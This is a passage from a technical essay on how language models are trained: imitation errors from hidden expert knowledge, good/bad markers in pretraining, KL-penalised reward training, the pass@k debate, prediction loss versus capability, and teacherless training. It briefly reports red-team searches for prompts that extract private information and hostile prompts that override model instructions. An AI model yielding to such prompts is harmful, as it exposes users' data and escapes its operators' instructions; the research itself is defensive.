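A related error can occur even if the user doesn't ask for any particular result. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model sees only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so it correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize.

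Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, because the expert opened each equally often. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because in its data the choice of a box was proof of where the prize was. The real chance is one half. In the notation of causal reasoning,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = ½,

where do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, without the knowledge that guided the expert.

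The error gets worse when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues worked through a case with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The imitated expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model plays machine 3. It treats the choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.25/0.75 = ⅓, so overall they double despite the loss.

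The model settled on the best machine in only one of three 20-round runs. In another, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. When Ortega and colleagues had the model learn only from the payouts, without treating its own choices as evidence, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

The same problem arises for language models because their training text comes from people who often knew things they didn't write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and outputs the name "Maxwell". Once the name is in the context, the model may treat it as written by someone who knew the answer and generate text in support of it. According to Ortega and colleagues, the error is small if the rest of the context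 already reveals what the writer knew. Training on more recorded text doesn't remove the error, because the people who wrote that text also knew things they left out.

Douglas and colleagues describe another version of the error, about the model's own future choices. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the recorded players chose at random, only a third of the winners started with a diamond. A model asked to win therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would follow a first diamond with two more and win. It avoids the best opening because most players who started with a diamond didn't choose two more. A language model might similarly avoid an ambitious proof method that most students get wrong, even if it could complete the proof.

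Training the model on its own attempts, labelled with their real results, reduces both errors. In the card game, the model would start with a diamond half the time after one round of retraining and two thirds of the time after a second. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this leads to an optimal policy, as long as the model starts with some chance of taking every action. They also trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and asked it to win against a random opponent. With a draw counted as half a win, the transformer scored 0.71 when it moved first, which rose to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games.

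Another experiment shows that correcting the error doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Experts opened a padlock with a five-digit code that changed each time and that the model couldn't see. Training the model on its own attempts greatly reduced its false confidence that it had opened the lock, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

### Text marked as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied conditioning on results to ordinary language models. They used an automatic scorer to rate each sentence or line of the training text, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained the model to predict the marked text with the usual loss. To generate text, they started with the "good" marker. The model could therefore learn from bad text without imitating it later.

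They trained networks with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. After ordinary training, the scorer gave samples an average probability of 0.0141 of being offensive. After training with markers, the average was 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The model with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Removing low-scoring documents also reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it left the model with less general ability than using markers did.

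Markers worked better when the model had them from the start of training. The model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013 on a measure of how much private information, such as email addresses, it revealed. Models that switched to markers for the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. The researchers then had another model search for prompts that would elicit private information. After ten rounds of searching, the first model did as badly as one that had switched to markers late did after a single round, but the scores were still getting worse when the search ended. Markers were less successful for code, where models trained on filtered data solved more programming problems.

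The gamble problem hardly arises in these experiments, because the score depends on the sentence itself and not on luck. What the marker means still depends on the scorer. A marker based on the forum users' votes, for example, would favour Sydney. Even an accurate marker only separates text above some threshold from text below it, so asking for "good" text gives a typical example of text above the threshold, not the best one.

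*Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a marker for the opposite purpose. The researchers inserted a warning token at random points in unsafe passages so that it took up 5 per cent of their length. When the model generates text, a search program steers away from continuations where the warning token becomes likely.

A marker in the text still has to compete with everything else in the context. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a formula. If f is the kind of source a text comes from and c is the context, an ordinary model predicts the next token x with probability

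P(x | c) = Σ P(x | c, f) P(f | c),

where the sum runs over all kinds of source. Whoever writes the context can therefore change P(f | c), the model's estimate of the source. In the earlier expert calculation, a model that gave an expert author a probability of 20 per cent was right 30 per cent of the time. If the user can set f to "expert" directly, the estimate drops out and the model is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the context suggests about the author. A persona prompt can't do this, because it is only more context.

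Castillo and colleagues built a model with 3 billion weights that receives such labels through a separate network. The main network can read this channel, but the text can't change it. They derived the channel's 844 labels from patterns in the activations of Google's Gemma 3. In their tests, the labels kept their influence under hostile prompts that overcame the instructions given to comparable models. One of those models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained on more than 20 times as many tokens.

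When the user sets no labels, this model predicts them from the text so far, so the context regains its influence. The labels also describe what a passage contains, but a user who wants the best answer needs a label for how well an answer works. If nobody has solved a problem, no text in the data can truthfully be labelled "solved" for it, so the network has to extrapolate from solved problems.

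## Training for reward after training for prediction

Reinforcement learning trains a model on new answers that it writes itself, rather than on existing text with labels such as "solved". A program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually do this after the prediction stage, so the model starts with what it has learned from recorded text.

### One step of reward training

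The perfect predictor of the Australian forum outputs "Sydney" half the time, "Canberra" 30 per cent of the time and "not sure" 20 per cent of the time. The rewards for these answers are 0, 1 and 0.4, so its expected reward is 0.38.

The training program samples an answer from the model, looks up its reward, and subtracts a baseline, which is usually close to the average reward. If the result is positive, the program changes the weights to make that answer more likely. If it is negative, the program makes the answer less likely. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give the formula for REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods of this kind. With q for the model's probabilities and c for the baseline, the average step is

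E[(r(x) − c) ∇ log q(x)].

Here ∇ log q(x) is the change to the weights that raises the log probability of answer x fastest, and E is the average over the model's own answers. Such methods are called policy gradients because the network is a policy and this expression is the gradient of its expected reward.

A prediction step also follows ∇ log q(x), but x comes from the recorded text and always has full weight. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes reward training as guess-and-check, in which the model trains on its own guesses with a prediction loss weighted by reward.

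In the forum example, the average step changes the score of each answer in proportion to q(x) [r(x) − J(q)], where J(q) is the expected reward. The score for Canberra changes by 0.3 × (1 − 0.38) = +0.186, for Sydney by −0.190 and for "not sure" by +0.004. The prediction loss would leave this model unchanged, because its probabilities already match the forum's.

A longer answer usually gets a single reward at the end. Its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so one training step raises or lowers the probability of all of them together, including tokens that had nothing to do with the result. Over many samples, the tokens that tend to lead to good answers gain the most probability, which is how reward training can find the best token. In the earlier multiplication example, "Let" becomes a more likely first token because "Let us work this out" usually leads to the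 right product, even though nobody scored "Let" itself.

The factor q(x) in the average step means that training hardly affects answers the model rarely gives. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a small model, DistilGPT2, which completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive one. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress because the model seldom produced an offensive output to penalise. The same problem affects rare good answers, since the program can't reward an answer that the model never produces.

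### What a KL penalty changes

If developers train only for expected reward, the best policy for the forum always says Canberra. In a real model, training too hard on an imperfect reward can produce degenerate text, so developers often add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With p for the base model's probabilities and b for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to maximise is

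F(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − b KL(q‖p).

The divergence is now KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], which is averaged over the model's own answers, whereas the KL(p‖q) in the prediction loss was averaged over the recorded text.

To find the best q, we can combine the two terms in one logarithm:

F(q) = −b Σ q(x) log [q(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/b))].

The products p(x) exp(r(x)/b) don't generally add up to 1. If Z is their sum, dividing by it gives a proper set of probabilities,

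q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

and the expression becomes

F(q) = b log Z − b KL(q‖q\*).

Z doesn't depend on q, and KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The maximum is therefore at q = q\*, which is the base probability times exp(reward/b), rescaled to sum to 1.

With b = 0.5, the multipliers are 1 for Sydney, 7.39 for Canberra and 2.23 for "not sure". The products are 0.50, 2.22 and 0.45, which add up to 3.16, so Canberra gets about 70 per cent. The table gives the results for other strengths and, in its last row, for a method that doesn't change the model:

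| Policy | Sydney | Canberra | "Not sure" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 |
| Optimum with b = 1 | 31% | 51% | 18% | 0.58 |
| Optimum with b = 0.5 | 16% | 70% | 14% | 0.76 |
| Optimum with b = 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.999 |
| Best of four samples | 6% | 76% | 18% | 0.83 |

The penalty also preserves the relative frequency of equally rewarded answers. If the base model produces "Canberra" three times as often as "It's Canberra" and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at three to one. Without the penalty, training could drop one of them.

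### Choosing the best of several samples

In the table's last row, a program samples four answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It returns Canberra unless none of the four is Canberra, which happens with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so the chance of getting Canberra is 76 per cent. With sixteen samples, the chance is 99.7 per cent.

This method, best-of-n, needs no training, but it needs a way to score the answers each time someone asks a question. A program can score code by running tests, but a forum user would have to know Australia's capital already to reliably score answers about it. Reward training needs scores only during training. Afterwards, the model can give a good answer on its first attempt if what it learned carries over to the new question.

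### Why the optimum is a form of conditioning

The formula for q\* has the same shape as Bayes' rule, with a prior probability multiplied by a likelihood. Imagine a judge who approves each answer with probability exp((r(x) − 1)/b), where 1 is the highest possible reward. With b = 0.5, the judge always approves Canberra, but approves "not sure" only 30 per cent of the time and Sydney 14 per cent of the time. If we sample from the base model and keep only approved answers, Canberra makes up

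0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.14) ≈ 70 per cent

of them, exactly as at the optimum. A model trained to this optimum therefore gives the base model's prediction of what an answer would be, given that the judge approved it. Zhao and colleagues use this correspondence in reverse. They define a distribution that favours low-reward outputs, and treat finding samples from it as a problem of probabilistic inference that reinforcement learning could also solve.

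The optimum is a conditional distribution, but it doesn't share the flaw of asking for a lucky result, because the judge approves an answer according to its average reward. If the safe action always gives a reward of 8, the gamble gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and each makes up half the records, their average rewards are 8 and 1. With b = 0.5, the optimum then chooses the gamble less than once in a million times.

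A judge who instead approved individual results in proportion to exp(payoff/b) would be about 55 times as likely to approve a winning gamble as a safe payoff. Even though only one gamble in ten wins, gambles would make up 85 per cent of the approved records. Reward training avoids this because it averages each action's payoff over luck before comparing actions.

### Answers the base model almost never gives

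If p(x) is zero, q\*(x) is zero too, however high the reward. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so for a real model the problem is answers with tiny probabilities. Suppose the base model produces a correct solution once in 10 billion attempts, and only correct solutions earn a reward of 1. With b = 0.1, the optimum makes a correct solution about 22,000 times as likely, which is still only about one in 450,000 attempts.

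Lowering b would raise this probability at the optimum, but training would still have to find the solution first, which would take 10 billion samples on average. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, adds that a limited number of samples can even shrink the range of answers that training works with.

Developers commonly sample a group of attempts at each problem and reinforce the correct ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem gives no useful signal when every attempt fails, and that these are the problems that most need a new method. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of sixteen contains a success only 1.6 per cent of the time.

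However, the formula treats each question separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on problems it can sometimes solve might make it better at ones it never solves. Comparisons of base and reward-trained models in 2025 started a dispute over whether this happens.

### Does reward training add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied training with verifiable rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct final answer or working code and 0 otherwise. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model needs to succeed reliably to score well at k = 1, but as k grows, it also gets credit for problems it rarely solves.

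Yue and colleagues compared several open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with versions trained for reward. On mathematics, the trained versions did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images, though the starting models in those tests had usually already had some post-training.

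Training can raise a model's score at k = 1 but lower it at k = 256. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of attempts and problem B on 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve both about 92 per cent of the time, while the trained model could solve only A.

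One objection is that a model given many attempts may guess the right answer. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on GSM8K school mathematics problems that each model solved on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to produce a program that passes all its tests.

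Another objection is that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer. On the paper's website, Yue and colleagues reply that the size of the probability matters. Training might find a solution with a chance of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but probably not one with a chance of one in 10 billion. They also discuss four competition problems that another group's trained model had solved and its starting model had not, with 64 attempts each. When allowed more attempts, the starting model solved three within 1,024 and the fourth after 5,120.

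*What Broke & Why* reports a smaller result that supports the same conclusion. Reward training raised Qwen3-14B's score by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt, but lowered it from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent with 64 attempts. That drop is about one problem in 30 and comes from a single trained model, so it is only weak additional evidence.

A trained model loses solutions, and so does worse at large k, because training uses a limited number of samples and because changes that help on some problems hurt on others. The KL optimum itself would not cause this drop. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/b), which can only raise them. Better training methods might therefore avoid the drop.

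Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model, could extend the range of problems it solves. Prediction training did what their reward training had not, because the stronger model's text contained methods the weaker model lacked. They say on their website that their results don't rule out reinforcement learning going beyond the base model, especially at a larger scale.

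### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Other researchers have found gains that remain even with many attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used a controlled setting to examine when this happens. Reward training improved the score on 128 attempts only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The paper argues that this explains the conflicting results, because pretraining already covers common mathematics and coding tests well, while the studies that found large gains used artificial tasks with little coverage.

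*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training can give a model new abilities by improving its performance on sub-tasks it can already solve, which it can then combine into lines of reasoning that were absent before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each right 20 per cent of the time. It completes all ten about once in 10 million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it completes all ten about 35 per cent of the time.

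The base model could in principle have produced the same solution, so reward training didn't make it possible. But nobody would have found the solution by sampling the base model 1,000 times, which is the sort of test Yue and colleagues used. The example is consistent with the mathematics of the KL optimum, but it contradicts the claim that reward training only makes existing successes more reliable.

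*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that a well-planned sequence of training problems can move the limit that ordinary reward training reaches. Some researchers also think the early experiments were too short. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports their view that a model can discover new solutions given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The survey concludes that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Where the base model often succeeds, reward training mostly makes it choose better among answers it already gives, but training may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

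*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) tested rival explanations by intervening on a base model while it worked on hard competition problems. Its subtitle attributes the gain from reward training to "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few decisions could matter a great deal in a long solution, since everything written afterwards depends on them. A base model can have nearly all the necessary skills and still go wrong at the one point where the usual next step is a bad one.

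### Sharpening a base model without training

If reward training mostly concentrates what a base model already has, better sampling might have the same effect. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes research that tries to get the reasoning of a reward-trained model directly from the base model. One simple method is majority voting, where a program samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer.

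Another method is to raise the probability of each whole answer to a power greater than 1, rescale the results and sample from them. Lowering the temperature, by contrast, sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier two-token example, A was the most likely first token, but B then C was the most likely pair. Raising the probabilities of whole pairs to the fourth power gives B then C a 51 per cent chance. The equivalent temperature of 0.25 gives it only 16 per cent, because it favours A at the first step. Sharpening whole answers takes account of how a first step turns out, as reward training does. It is much harder to carry out, because a program can't list every possible answer and has to approximate the result with many samples.

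The KL optimum explains what this sharpening does. If the reward for an answer is its own log probability under the base model, then

q\*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(log p(x)/b) = p(x)^(1 + 1/b),

so raising probabilities to the fourth power is the same as reward training with b = ⅓. The model is being rewarded for giving answers that it already considers likely. On the Australian forum, this would raise the chance of Sydney from 50 to 87 per cent. Sharpening can improve a model's mathematics if correct solutions agree and wrong ones differ, but it has no other information about which answers are right. A reward based on checked answers supplies exactly that.

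### Why reward training can learn faster

Tsilivis and colleagues give a mathematical account of why training a model for prediction and then for reward works better than training it for prediction alone. They assume that correct, detailed demonstrations of a task are present but rare in the training text.

The main task is parity. The model receives d numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. Some training examples contain only the answer. The rest, a share s of the total, list the running products before the answer: the first number, then the product of the first two, and so on. Learning to compute the product of 50 numbers in one step is extremely hard for a neural network, because changing any one number flips the answer, but learning to multiply by one more number at a time is easy.

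After prediction training, the model therefore writes out the working with probability s and gets the right answer. Otherwise, it gives a short answer that is right half the time. Its accuracy under sampling is s + (1 − s)/2, or 62.5 per cent when s is 25 per cent.

Greedy decoding does worse. The first running product is just the first input number, and a guessed answer happens to equal that number half the time. Once the model has written it, the chance that it is in a long answer is

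s / [s + (1 − s)/2] = 2s / (1 + s).

This chance is above one half only if s is greater than ⅓. When s is 25 per cent, the chance is 40 per cent, so the most likely next token is the end marker, and the model stops after what amounts to a guess. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this threshold holds in a simplified model and found about the same threshold in transformers. With 50 input numbers and s at 25 per cent, a transformer using greedy decoding did no better than random guessing after training on more than 12 million examples.

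They then switched to rewarding correct answers. After only a few training sequences, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100 per cent, and the answers grew from one number to 50. Rewarding correct answers favours long ones because they are always correct, whereas short ones are correct only half the time. If a program keeps the correct answers and trains the model to predict them, the odds of a long answer double in each round. Starting at 25 per cent, one ideal round raises the share of long answers to 40 per cent, already above the threshold. Starting at one in 1,000, passing the threshold would take nine rounds.

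The same mechanism appeared in GPT-2 models trained on multiplication and in Llama models trained on a mixture of long and short solutions to standard mathematics problems. In the parity experiments, reward training sometimes failed if it started before the model had learned the working properly. With only 11 or 12 input numbers, prediction training alone eventually succeeded.

These results fit the view that reward training concentrates existing ability, since the model already produced correct working a quarter of the time. They also show that concentrating this ability can have a large effect, here raising accuracy from chance to perfect. A prompt could do the same in this task. If a user wrote the first two running products into the context, the model would already be partway through a long answer and could continue it. But the user would need to know which kind of answer works, which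 reward training finds out by trial and error.

### What the AI proofs of 2026 add

In 2026, AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. In December, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. No training document contained these results, so systems first trained on human text can do more than reproduce what people have already worked out.

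It is harder to say how much each part of the training contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the prediction losses of the company's base models, where loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. That suggests better prediction helped, but OpenAI also trains its models to reason through reinforcement learning, and the published losses don't separate the two effects.

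A proof found by a reward-trained system could also have had some probability under its base model. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 tokens, only one token works at each point, and the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.9. The chance of producing the whole proof is then about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁸. If training raised each probability to 0.9999, the chance would be about 37 per cent. This example exaggerates the difficulty, because real proofs allow many wordings and a system can correct its mistakes, but it shows how a proof can be possible under the base model and still be too unlikely for a mathematician to get from it.

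The proofs are therefore good evidence of what systems can do when they combine prediction, reward training, long reasoning and often many attempts. To learn what reward training contributed, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, amount of computation and means of checking its work.

### What the prediction loss misses

Pachocki still thinks the prediction loss is the best single measure of progress. In his view, developers' many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's claim that surprising new capabilities mainly come from "progress on compression", another name for better prediction. Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on limits to how low the loss may go until they can better understand and monitor their models.

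Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

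| OpenAI model | Prediction loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four but scored 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that the loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

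Part of o1 and o3's lead over GPT-4o comes from using more computation on each question, because they write out long reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o does not. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reward training. The loss doesn't measure the gain from this extra computation either. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's essay acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity.

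Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of recent progress is not explained by lower loss. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The 6.9 points include all improvement over time apart from lower loss, not just the effect of reinforcement learning.

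The balance between the two stages has changed. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and infers that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, adds that capability scores have not accelerated as much.

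Even for base models, performance on a given task doesn't always improve predictably as the loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed existing results and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 per cent of cases.

The forum example shows how much the two measures can differ. The optimal policy for b = 0.1 outputs Canberra 99.8 per cent of the time, but its expected loss when predicting the forum is 6.03, compared with 1.03 for the base model. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

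This also makes a limit on the loss easy to evade. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding other objectives to the prediction loss. Such changes could make the measured loss worse without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, and customers wouldn't notice, because they don't pay for a low loss. Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can do more damage.

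## Proposals to change the pretraining loss itself

Reward training normally comes after the prediction stage and leaves that stage unchanged. Some researchers want to change the prediction stage itself. Some of them object to its target, because even a perfect predictor of the Australian forum answers "Sydney" half the time. Others think that networks do not learn to predict recorded text well, and make mistakes even where the context determines what comes next. These problems need different remedies, because a new loss could make a network a much better predictor that still answers "Sydney".

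### Errors that build up during generation

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argued in a 2024 lecture that small errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the argument in a formula. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is about

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Better prediction makes errors less frequent, but they still accumulate in longer answers. Cutting the error rate per token from 1 to 0.1 per cent raises the chance that a 200-token answer is entirely right from 13 to 82 per cent, but a 2,000-token answer still has only a 14 per cent chance of being entirely right.

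Errors don't accumulate in this way if the model can recover from them. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token and, once wrong, a 50 per cent chance of recovering at each token, it is off track about 2 per cent of the time, however long the answer. Models that check their work are closer to this case, so the formula is of little use for predicting their errors.

Bachmann and Nagarajan instead argue that, for some tasks, training on recorded text doesn't produce a good next-token predictor in the first place. In those cases, adding a program that checks and backtracks couldn't recover the right answer, because the network never learned how to find it.

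### A shortcut in the training text

Their example is a route-finding task on an underground map with one central station and several lines, each running outwards to its own terminus. The prompt lists the links between neighbouring stations in random order, then names the centre and one terminus. The model has to write the stations from the centre to that terminus. The route is easy to find by working backwards from the terminus, because each station has only one neighbour closer to the centre.

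During training, however, the context includes the earlier part of the correct route. Once it contains the first station after the centre, the network can find each later station by looking up the only link that leads outwards from the one before, without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse whose arithmetic relied on its trainer's involuntary cues.

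The shortcut fails only for the first station, because several lines leave the centre. To predict that station, the network has to trace the whole route back from the terminus. But it has already learned to predict the later stations by looking them up, so the loss on those stations no longer helps it learn to work backward. It has to discover every step from the loss on a single token. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct steps would do no better than a random one.

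Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each network on 200,000 maps until it reproduced the training routes perfectly, then tested it on new maps of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of routes that GPT-2 Large got completely right. For the second column of results, they replaced the earlier part of the route with dummy tokens during training, so the network had to predict every station from the map alone. For the last column, the network wrote the route backwards.

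| Map | Ordinary training | Route hidden during training | Route reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 short lines | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 long lines | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 short lines | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 short lines | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 short lines | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, the network picked a line at random. When the researchers placed it on a randomly chosen line, it followed that line to the end at least 99.7 per cent of the time, except on the maps with 20 lines. So it had learned the shortcut almost perfectly. Mamba, which is not a transformer, failed in the same way.

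Errors hardly accumulated in this task. Given the correct first station, a small transformer almost always completed the route, even when the route had 40 stations. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) points out that the two problems can combine, because a model that never learned the crucial early token will get that token wrong and then continue from its own mistake.

The prediction loss does penalise this failure. On a new map with five lines, guessing the first station gives a loss of log 5, or 1.61, whereas a network that had learned the backward method would have a loss of zero. The target is therefore correct, but training doesn't reach it.

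Hiding the route, which researchers call teacherless training, changes the loss for an answer r₁, r₂, … to a prompt p from

−Σ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

to

−Σ log P(rᵢ | p, dummy tokens).

With the shortcut gone, GPT-2 Large learned the stations nearest the terminus first and worked back towards the centre. But the new loss is harder to minimise: on the maps in the table where it failed, the network couldn't fit even its training examples, and a small transformer trained from scratch succeeded only on the simplest map. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a later study of the same task, notes that the method worked inconsistently.

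Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure. They suspect that it affects stories, where an author may plan the resolution before writing the conflict. A model that has the conflict in its context can predict the resolution fairly easily, so it may never learn how the author planned the conflict. There is some evidence of a milder effect outside route-finding, since a small transformer learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when training hid the earlier digits of the answer.

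A model that can write out its working can avoid the problem more simply, by tracing the route backwards before giving it forwards. It still has to learn to do this, either from text that contains such working or from a reward for correct routes.

### Predicting several tokens at once

The route task has only one right answer. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks with many right answers, where a model should produce a valid answer it hasn't seen before. The paper's everyday example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever writes the riddle has to think of "sneakers" before choosing spies and shoes, although the word comes last.

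One of their tasks has the same structure. Each "parent" has several "children", and the model must write two children followed by the parent they share. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. With 100 parents and 50 children each, this requires learning 5,000 parent-child links. But once two children are in the context, the model can look up their parent, so training doesn't encourage it to choose the parent in advance. Instead, it learns which children appear together, and there are about 250,000 ordered pairs to learn. Training can still succeed, but it needs far more data.

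In another task, the model has to write a shuffled list of links that would join into a circle. Reversing the order of the tokens can't help, because no link naturally comes before the others.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using either the ordinary loss or a mixture of the ordinary and teacherless losses. They scored each version by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. The mixture raised the score on all four tasks, by nearly five times on the two that involved recalling links. Most of the difference arose because the model trained with the ordinary loss repeated its training examples far more often.

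They also tested a diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. It had about 90 million weights and scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size. Teacherless training helped GPT-2 much less at that size and sometimes not at all.

The gains were much smaller on realistic text. When larger GPT-2 models summarised news articles, those trained to predict several tokens at once wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset, but didn't always do so on another. Even in the artificial tasks, some models of every kind produced far less variety than they should have. Nagarajan and colleagues didn't test whether reinforcement learning or written reasoning would close the gap.

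These methods address the complaint that networks don't learn to predict well. They still score the model against recorded text, so better learning brings its output closer to what people wrote. When an answer is a single token, as in the forum example, predicting several tokens of the answer at once is the same as predicting one, so the best-scoring model still gives Sydney a probability of 50 per cent.

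### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Other proposals bring reinforcement learning into pretraining. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, let a model write a chain of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward for a thought c is the improvement it makes to the prediction of the recorded token x:

r(c) = log P(x | context, c) − log P̄(x | context).

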